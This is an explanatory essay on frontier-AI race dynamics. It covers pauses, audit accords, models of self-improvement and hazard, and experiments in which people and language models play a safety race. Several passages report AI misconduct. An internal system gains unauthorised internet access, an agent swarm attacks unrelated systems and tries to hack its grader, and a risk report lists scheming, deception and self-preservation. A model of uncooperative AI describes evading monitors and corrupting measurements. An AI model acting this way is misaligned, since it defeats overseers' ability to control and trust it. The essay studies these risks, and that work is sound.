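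A stop can be just as hard to see. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal system gained limited internet access. Infobae reports that the company published an account of its safety measures on 18 November, almost seven weeks after the pause ended. A rival that first learned of the pause from that account could not have joined it. OpenAI paused to deal with a safety failure and wasn't asking rivals to do the same. A company that did want its rivals to follow would have to tell them much sooner, and in a way they could check.

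#### The promised audits

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September 2026 that could give outsiders a better view of their work. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a review by each company's board. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

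These audits could reveal dangerous behaviour that a company would otherwise keep to itself, but they are a weak check on racing. The controls are meant to keep models from, for example, getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so a company could pass an audit while advancing at full speed. The published commitments also don't require auditors to tell the other companies whether a firm has slowed down, and no Chinese developer has signed.

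The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. President Trump called the accord's standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In the models, such a promise has little effect unless a rival can see when a company breaks it.

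OpenAI has gone further than the accord requires by naming four outside evaluators and describing their access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones. METR will carry out two assessments focused on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The evaluators can receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

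This is close to the embedded evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh have in mind. Someone with that access could probably tell whether a large training run had stopped, and might notice if a company was secretly speeding up. But the assessments concern alignment and monitoring, and a report that appears months later would do little to shorten the detection lag. To support a joint slowdown, the evaluators would need permission to tell rivals promptly whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed limit. OpenAI would have little reason to give that permission unless its rivals allowed the same inspection of their own training runs.

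## How do risk and safety change as systems improve themselves?

A report on a developer's progress goes out of date sooner if AI is speeding up AI research. Most of the game models give every developer the same fixed top speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, that fixed speed limits how far a firm can pull ahead before its rival notices. If safety research and the pacing rival advance at half the speed of a racing firm, a year of secret racing produces a lead equal to half a year's progress at racing speed. If the hidden systems double only the racing firm's speed, the lead after a year is three times as large.

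A pause would then take longer to work, because the faster firm would be further above the safety threshold and safety research would need three years to catch up instead of one. If the hazard is a constant 5% a year while the firm is above the threshold, the total risk from the race and the pause would rise from 9.5% to 18.1%. The risk rises because the firm moves faster while people take as long as before to react. If the firm stopped after six months, having made as much progress as the slower firm makes in a year, the total risk would still be 9.5%. The risk would also rise less if AI sped up safety research.

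### Speed that depends on capability

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how fast self-improvement could go. Many economic models of the process use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is capability and r measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, but the equation could still describe part of the path well.

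When capability grows faster than exponentially, the leader's relative advantage widens even if its lead in time stays the same. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, a leader three months ahead would be 1.7 times as capable as its rival after three months, 3.4 times after six and 9.2 times after a year. With steady growth of 10% a month, the ratio would stay at about 1.33.

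Growth like this need not lead to a singularity. If progress depends on capability in some other way, so that dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinite capability is

∫ dA / f(A), taken from today's capability to infinity.

A singularity occurs only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity, although capability grows as an exponential of an exponential.

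Ord's main objection to these equations is that they treat improvement as continuous. A developer has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, T, and proves that a singularity requires two things:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

There is no singularity if the generation time has a minimum, however large the gains. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

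Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. New chip-making machines can take decades, and better methods for the main training run take months. Changes to the software around a model may take seconds, but they would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up, settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. That could still be dangerous, since a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year.

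Shorter generations undermine the assumption that a rival can respond after each release. With a detection lag of six months, a rival can respond before the next generation is ready if each one takes a year, but if each takes a month, the developer may be six generations further on by the time the rival detects a release. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times.

### When improvements amplify themselves

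Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Capability x grows according to

dx/dt = r(t) × f(x(t)) × e^Φ.

Here r is the basic research effort, f falls as the remaining problems get harder, and Φ is the boost that AI gives to research. The boost depends on how capable AI was a time τ earlier, because an improvement takes that long to reach the next system. Whether improvements amplify themselves depends on

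R = χa/σ.

The recursive gain a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity. Only a share χ of that gain remains after testing, training and deployment, while σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. With a = 6, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R = aχ/σ is 1.5, so a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next. If σ rises to 4, R falls to 0.75 and the effect shrinks with each cycle.

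In the basic model, extra money or computing power speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore possible with R below 1, and R can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. Because of the delay τ, the effect of a small improvement can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ, however much a developer spends. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least ten months to double.

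Players in a Markov perfect equilibrium typically base their choices on current capabilities and safety. In Burtsev's model, they cannot tell from capability alone how much time they have. The scenarios in the table all start at the same capability. AGI lies halfway to the limit of current methods, and ASI lies four fifths of the way.

| Recursive gain a | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
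|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the first row to match expert surveys and chose the gains to show different patterns, since nobody has measured them. The dates are therefore not forecasts. But a gain of 6 cuts the time to AGI to about a third, and the interval after AGI to about a twenty-seventh. A government that planned its response around the date of AGI could badly misjudge how long it had afterwards.

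Rivals can also speed each other up by copying ideas, sharing software or hiring each other's staff. R for the whole group is then the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of how strongly each developer's improvements raise its own and its rivals' productivity. For example, two identical labs might each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Together they would have an R of 1.1, so their improvements would be amplified, although neither lab's would be if it worked alone.

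Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out this link between developers' speeds. If the link is strong, a lab that pauses its research also slows its rival, so the lab loses less ground than it would in those models.

### How much research has sped up

After examining Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with much uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

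Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This complicates any agreement on pacing, because evidence that lets rivals check a developer's speed may also help them match it. Company reports may not be enough either, since METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

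The estimate could be too high, because it relies on tasks with easily checked answers and compares recent progress with what may have been an unusually slow period. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If AI didn't speed up half of a researcher's work, then even finishing the other half instantly would only double their output.

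A doubling of speed doesn't show that R is above 1, since Burtsev's model allows rapid progress without self-amplification. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. The doubling still matters for detection, because as much progress now happens during a six-month lag as happened during a one-year lag before.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI has described how AI is speeding up its research. At the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

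### When a lead becomes permanent

A head start matters more if it grows by itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two economies competing with AI that can do all human work. In the simplest case, capital moves quickly and there is enough hardware for all the AI that each economy wants to use. Once the initial advantage has ended, the leader's lead in technology, x, and its lead in deployment, z, follow

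dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

Both leads are logarithms of the ratio between the two sides, so zero means parity. A negative λ means that the follower naturally catches up. The other two terms work against this: β measures how much the leader learns from wider use of its AI, and ρ measures how much better technology widens that use. The leads fade only if

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ.

In one example, both λs are −0.2 and the leader starts 50% ahead in technology and deployment. After about seven years, both leads have shrunk to 22% if β and ρ are 0.1, or grown to 125% if they are 0.3. An advantage can therefore become permanent even if rivals copy the technology and no AI improves itself. If AI research makes λₓ positive, the leads grow whatever the other values are.

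Even when hardware is scarce, a leader can pull away from the follower if it spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of values and found that early leads sometimes faded and sometimes grew into extreme dominance. Help for the follower worked much better while the gap was small, and did little once self-improving technology had opened a large one. How often each outcome occurred deserves little weight, because many of the ranges are guesses. The model also leaves out loss of control, so a larger lead never makes the leader's systems more dangerous.

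In the two-lab example, a lasting lead would weaken the incentive for restraint. At a hazard of 2%, a lab that releases while the other holds back can expect a payoff of 8.97, compared with 10 if it also holds back. Releasing would become worthwhile if it also brought a permanent advantage of 0.14 a round, a little over a quarter of the original gain. If the advantage grew by 5% a round, starting at 0.09 would be enough. The lab that is behind also has a reason to act early, since it may have no effective response later.

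### Why the path of the hazard matters

Loss of control is not inevitable just because developers keep releasing new systems. A constant hazard of 5% per release does make it certain in the end. But if the hazard starts at 5% and halves at every release, the chance of never losing control is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 90%.

In general, let pₙ be the hazard of the nth release. As long as no single release is certain to end in disaster, the chance of never losing control is above zero exactly when

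p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

The hazard has to approach zero quickly enough for its sum over all releases to stay finite. If the nth release has a hazard of 5% divided by n, the sum still grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Hazard of the nth release | Total risk over 20 releases | Over 1,000 releases | If releases never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 64% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 5% divided by n | 17% | 31% | 100% |
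| 5%, halved each time | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

The sum is over releases, not years, so shorter generation times can add a lot of risk in a short period. In Solomonoff's example, generations eleven to twenty would together take less than a day and a half. At a constant 5% risk per generation, the chance of losing control in that time would be 40%. A minimum generation time would prevent anything so extreme, but making ten releases a year instead of one would still raise the yearly risk from 5% to 40%.

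A falling hazard also weakens the threat that supports restraint. In the two-lab example, holding is worth 10. Breaking ranks is worth 7.40 at a constant hazard of 5%, 9.71 if the hazard starts at 5% and halves with every release, and 10.10 if it starts at 2.5% and halves, so the threat fails in the last case. As with risk compensation, the prospect of safer systems can make a race more tempting. A rising hazard has the opposite effect. A constant hazard of 0.5% is too low to support restraint, but if it doubled with every release, breaking ranks would be worth only 5.70.

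#### An early game with an accelerating danger

*Press your luck*, a three-part series on LessWrong, uses a board game to explore a rising hazard. The name refers to games in which players decide when to stop taking a growing risk. In the opening example, six players watch repeated rolls of a die. A player can stop and keep the total so far, but a six wipes out the score of everyone still in. The player who keeps the most gets a bonus, which tempts players to stay in longer.

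The AI version has four to eight players, who run companies or academic groups. Each has a program with scores of 101 for power and safety, and companies also have a program for winning market share. Every turn represents a year, in which a player improves one score by multiplying it by the program's power and dividing by 100. A player who improves only power therefore goes through these values:

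101, 103, 107, 115, 133, 177, 314, 986, 9,730, 947,000, 8.97 billion.

Players can launch a program deliberately, leaving it to improve itself without human supervision. Each year they also roll a die to see whether it launches itself. The probability is zero at the first eight values, then one sixth, one half and one at the next three. A launched program secretly takes over its player's decisions and keeps increasing its power.

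The game ends once a program's power passes 10 billion. A final roll against that program's safety score decides whether everybody loses. If they don't all lose, a company that launched the program deliberately wins. Academics who publicly agreed to a launch by one of them win together. If the program launched itself, the company with the highest market score and the academic with the highest safety score win.

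Because power speeds up every kind of research, academic players have no reason to work on safety until just before power becomes dangerous, when little time is left. A player who stopped improving power at 986 would need eight years of safety work to guarantee a good ending, but a rival who kept improving it would lose control within three years. A player who watched only the record of past accidents would see no warning before that point. The series reports no systematic results, but it notes that the world tends to end badly when players disagree about whether a shared loss is better than a rival's victory.

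### Can oversight keep up?

More capable systems can help people supervise AI, but only if they cooperate. The research group EleutherAI models this by dividing the AI labour that builds future systems into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is behaviour that thorough later audits would flag and that tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. The uncooperative share q changes according to

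dq/dσ = γ(Fᵤ/F − q).

Here σ measures the growth of AI labour, not time, and is unrelated to Burtsev's σ. Fᵤ/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. Uncooperative work comes from existing uncooperative systems and from "leakage", in which cooperative systems or people produce it by accident. Monitoring and repairs remove some of this uncooperative work.

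A simplified version shows how much depends on repairs. Suppose both kinds of work reproduce equally well, human labour has become negligible, and repairs turn uncooperative work into cooperative work without losing any of it. If k is the rate of leakage and f is the share of uncooperative work that repairs catch, q settles at

(1 − f)k / (f + (1 − f)k).

With leakage of 6%, the uncooperative share of the work, q, settles at 25% if repairs catch 15% of uncooperative work, and at 10% if they catch 35%. If repairs catch none, any leakage, however small, eventually makes all the work uncooperative.

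In the full model, f changes as people and cooperative AI improve monitoring, uncooperative AI develops ways to evade it, and growing automation makes mistakes harder to find. In EleutherAI's central case, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%, well above the 10% that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Either tripling the effort on monitoring or fixing known problems six times as fast would keep the share below 10%.

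In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, by contrast, safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms build. EleutherAI's model also treats loss of control as gradual, with no single release determining the outcome.

The 25% figure is very uncertain. EleutherAI treats all observed misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which it acknowledges is not true today. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. The model also keeps safety effort fixed, although a visible rise in misbehaviour might prompt developers to do more. Treating all uncooperative work as equally able to reproduce itself could instead make the model too optimistic, since the risk could be much greater if that ability varied widely.

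Observed misbehaviour gives some warning in the model. About 35% of the simulated futures end well. That share is 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour catches up with human labour, and 29% among the rest. But for every future that ends well, there is one that ends badly whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it, so a developer can't prove that it is safe by pointing to a clean record.

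## How people and language models play these games

The models so far assume that players choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, given what they expect their rivals to do. Researchers have started to test that assumption by having people and language models play a simplified AI race.

The race comes from *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). At every step, developers choose whether to take safety precautions. Skipping them makes a developer s times as fast, but a developer that always skips them loses everything with probability p. Developers in this model tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race for a large prize, everyone is better off if all play safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two cutoffs are 33% and 78%. When p is between the cutoffs, unsafe play takes over even though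 it leaves everyone worse off.

### A race between people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In each round, they chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Both moves advance the technology, so playing safe is closer to pacing than to holding.

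If both players chose the safe option, each earned 1 point per round, and if both chose the unsafe option, each earned 2. If only one chose the unsafe option, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who came second faced no risk and kept the points from each round.

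The table shows what a player would expect to earn if both players stuck to one kind of move throughout. The last column shows how often people played unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | People's unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59.0 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
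| 90% | 59.0 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

Always playing unsafe earns more than always playing safe until the maximum risk reaches about 51.5% if the rival always plays safe, or about 92.1% if the rival always plays unsafe. The second cutoff is so high because a safe player is certain to lose to an unsafe one and earns only 5.4 points, so it gives up little by playing unsafe instead. Between the cutoffs, each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the race is a stag hunt.

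At a maximum risk of 10%, both players earn slightly more if both race, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. It would be one only at maximum risks between about 13% and 51.5%, and none of the three groups played in that range.

The 90% group should have played safe much more often than the 60% group. In the 60% group, a player who considered only these two strategies should have played safe if the rival was at least 68% likely to do the same. In the 90% group, the threshold was 3%. Fernández Domingos and Han planned this comparison in advance and expected more caution at 90%, but the two groups played unsafe about equally often.

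The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players took more risks, but 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference in risk-taking is not statistically significant in the analysis that adjusts for players' backgrounds and treats decisions within a pair as related.

People could also react to each other's moves. If a rival always plays safe, a player who opens with one unsafe move and then copies the rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that one unsafe move carries a risk of only 6.7%. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels when players can use such strategies.

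Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that includes these strategies. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, the model's main settings predict unsafe play in 99%, 98% and 2% of decisions as the maximum risk rises. People showed no comparable drop. The model matches their play better only when higher-paid strategies spread much more slowly and players switch strategies at random more often.

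#### Does falling behind make people reckless?

People seem to have responded more to their rival than to the risk. When a player had just played safe and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. Part of this increase may reflect that some pairs were more reckless throughout. In the preregistered type of analysis, which accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the odds rise by only about a third, and the increase is not quite statistically significant.

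The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each additional step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

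Unsafe moves also create leads, so players who make them tend to end up in front. Winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The experiment therefore offers only weak support for the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a player who is behind may take risks to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis of race position was exploratory and doesn't establish cause and effect.

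The stakes were also small, with a maximum bonus of £5, and each player decided alone. A company has executives, investors and safety staff who may disagree, and its much larger stakes could make it either more careful or more aggressive.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven language models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People averaged 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

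The models also differed in how they responded to risk. These are the rates of unsafe play for five of them:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk, playing unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. At both levels, this is close to what earns two players the most if they choose alike. But copies of one model have good reason to expect each other to choose alike, which removes much of the difficulty of a stag hunt. Two companies that used different models, or gave the same model different instructions, would face a harder problem.

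GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently from people. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven recurring patterns. People used all eleven, while half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. Replacing people with one language model in such experiments would therefore hide most of the variety in how people play.

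The researchers varied how the prompt described the company's executive to a model, in six steps from most cautious to most willing to take risks. Moving from the first description to the last raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that delegated such decisions to a model could therefore strongly influence the outcome through its choice of prompt. People's own appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

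It is unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The researchers did not report this test for the other seven models, which may have done much better. Showing Qwen the immediate consequences of each choice, without changing the game, raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%.

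#### Races with more than two players

In Han and colleagues' model, safe play is harder to sustain with more competitors because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless developer, who then wins. In a short race with s = 1.5, safe play spreads only when the risk exceeds 78% with two developers, or 94% with five.

The experiments with language models do not show a steady increase. Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in the larger groups:

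| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe play rose from 54% against one rival to 84% against two, but the extra rival may have had little to do with the increase. The researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, and the researchers did not run a matching two-player race.

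When the prompt did not describe the executive's attitude, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect the order reversed because unsafe play had put those leaders in front.

### Safety dilemmas described in words

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider range of problems. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each built around a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. Each of 15 models played both sides of every scenario once.

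The models reached the outcome with the highest total benefit for the two players in 61% of cases. Results varied widely between games and models. In the table, chicken is a game where each player wants to stand firm if the other gives way, but both suffer most if neither gives way.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
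| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

If a greater shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, cooperation should become easier. Gemini 3 Flash fits that prediction well, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues used different stories for the two games, so their results don't isolate the effect of the danger. A better test would keep the story fixed and change only the danger in it.

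Models also made selfish choices more often when the scenarios looked more like game theory. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes by about 11 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A model that cooperates in a story about weapons may therefore behave differently when the same decision is presented as a table of payoffs.

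Cobben and colleagues then extended the prompts to describe ways of helping the players cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in chicken, where the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often stood firm when told that the other side would give way.

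The mediator and the contracts existed only as descriptions in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could enforce a deal between real developers. The players also chose only once, so they couldn't make the threats that support restraint in repeated games.

### Experiments in which everyone loses

In the race experiments, a player can stay safe by coming second, whereas the dispute over restraint is about a disaster that everyone suffers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* lists this difference among its limitations, and it greatly affects the predicted cutoffs.

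If a setback wiped out both players' points, the 51.5% cutoff would stay the same, but the 92.1% cutoff would disappear. A safe player facing an unsafe one would run the same risk as its rival and still lose the race, so playing unsafe too would be the better choice at any risk below 100%. This is the same trap as in the two-lab example.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of a shared disaster in their theoretical model. Sharing the disaster changed little in short races, because a safe developer that loses the race has little left to lose. It made unsafe play more common in long races, where income from each round matters more than the final prize. In one case without monitoring, developers who start safe and then copy their rival do better than reckless ones if the risk of disaster is above 25% when the disaster is private, but only if it is above 50% when the disaster is shared.

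No experiment on AI races seems to have included a permanent, shared disaster, but economists have studied related games. In one, group members take as much as they like from a common resource, and the more they take in total, the more likely it is to collapse and end the game for everyone. Groups playing this game have destroyed the resource quickly.

More encouraging evidence comes from collective-risk games, in which people pay into a common fund and may all lose their savings if it falls short. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) cites earlier research in which a higher risk generally led to more cooperation. That counts against the idea that people ignore a danger because it is shared. But these games have no prize for getting ahead of the others, and that prize is why rivals release in the models of AI release decisions.

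In *Is Adversity a School of Wisdom?*, Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2017) had groups of four play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with random losses. People cooperated more, and more steadily, when cooperation made a loss less likely than when it made the loss smaller. Holding back an AI release also makes a loss less likely rather than smaller.

*Risk and Cooperation* (Vesely and Wengström, 2017) compared risks that struck all players together with risks that struck them separately. Cooperation in these games usually declines over repeated rounds, but both kinds of risk prevented the decline.

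According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), people are more likely to cooperate in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma when another round is more likely. In an AI race that could end in a shared disaster, every release makes another round less likely, which may discourage cooperation.

#### A direct test

Two people could play the two-lab example as an experiment, using the payoffs in its first table and a 90% chance of another round in place of the discount factor. A loss of control would end the match for both. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) offers a suitable format for a repeated game. Students played 20 matches with randomly assigned partners, which gave them time to learn.

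The experiment would need several hazards, and for each of them one group that saw the rival's past choices and one that didn't. (The second group would also have to learn its earnings only after the match, since a player could otherwise work out what the rival had done.) If people respond to threats of future release, the results should follow this pattern:

| Hazard per round of release | Past choices visible | Past choices hidden |
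|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Both release | Both release |
| 2% | Holding is possible | Both release |
| 10% | Holding is possible | Holding is possible |

Tan's argument that the catastrophe cancels out predicts release in every cell, as long as players expect their rivals to release. The experimenters should therefore ask players how likely they think their rival is to hold, and pay them for accurate answers. They could then compare the answers with the earlier thresholds for trying restraint, which were 33% at a 2% hazard and 11% at a 10% hazard. If players who expected restraint still released at the 10% hazard, pessimism about rivals could not explain the race. If they held and only the pessimists released, Tan would be right about how pessimists behave but wrong to treat racing as unavoidable.

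Another group could face the same hazard in a version where only players who release can lose. Comparing this group with players who share the hazard would show whether people take more risks when their own caution can't protect them from others' releases.

Another version could test how much the contest matters by giving both players a benefit from every release and then removing the extra reward for releasing alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule for all labs when racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. It predicts 69% when full speed carries a 25% risk.

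## Can the models' inputs be measured, and do they fit what developers did?

An experimenter can set the hazard, the prize and the chance of another round before the game starts. Developers have to estimate these values, and an estimate helps only if it is precise enough to show which side of a model's cutoff they are on.

### The hazard

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They don't offer the 5% as an estimate or specify a time period for it.

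The missing time period matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's September model. The table shows how the equilibria depend on the chance of disaster within ten years of racing if the hazard above the safety threshold is constant, profits follow the earlier pacing example, and the unit of time is ten years.

| Speed of safety research, as a share of racing speed | Racing is an equilibrium, pacing is not | Both are equilibria | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing is not |
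|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 39% | 39% to 63% | above 63% |
| 80% | below 18% | 18% to 33% | above 33% |
| 90% | below 10% | 10% to 18% | above 18% |

If the 5% covers the whole decade, the firms race in every row, despite a danger that the institute's report treats as a national priority. If the 5% applies to each year, the ten-year risk is 40%. Both equilibria then exist in the first row, and racing is no longer an equilibrium in the other two rows.

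Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose watching for seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that go wrong in new situations, and gradual drift. They find that all seven have already appeared, in settings ranging from controlled experiments to real use. Their warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, where control has fundamentally failed.

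These levels rank the evidence but don't give a probability, so they can't supply a hazard. It can also be unclear which level an incident belongs at. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. An isolated incident belongs at level 2, but Amodei adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, which points to level 3. The criteria for level 4 also include three or more of the behaviours in a single case.

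EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI work comes closer to producing a number. An early warning system built on it would start when nearly all the work was cooperative, and would alert developers to any drift away from cooperation while they could still correct it. The system would not be guaranteed to work once uncooperative AI systems were strong enough to corrupt the measurements.

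Monitors could follow the trend in misbehaviour even if they caught only a tenth of it, provided that tenth was representative. But they would have nothing to count if a system behaved well until it found a good opportunity, and a more sensitive detector can make misbehaviour seem to rise when it hasn't. The forecast is also very sensitive to how effectively uncooperative work reproduces itself, which nobody can yet estimate well. If it did so only 3% or 4% more effectively than in EleutherAI's central case, uncooperative work would take over completely.

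### Why a clean record says little

Developers have released many systems without a permanent loss of control. Even if every release carried the same hazard, it would take about 150 safe releases to rule out a hazard above 2% with 95% confidence. It would take more than 500 to rule out a hazard above 0.58%, the level at which the grim trigger begins to work in the two-lab example.

The larger problem is that the next system is more capable than the earlier ones. Suppose people consider two possibilities equally likely. Either every release carries a 2% risk, or the first twenty are safe and each later one carries a 20% risk. Before any release, they would put the risk of the twenty-first at 11%. After twenty safe releases, they would raise that estimate to almost 13%, because the second possibility guaranteed such a record and is now more likely than the first.

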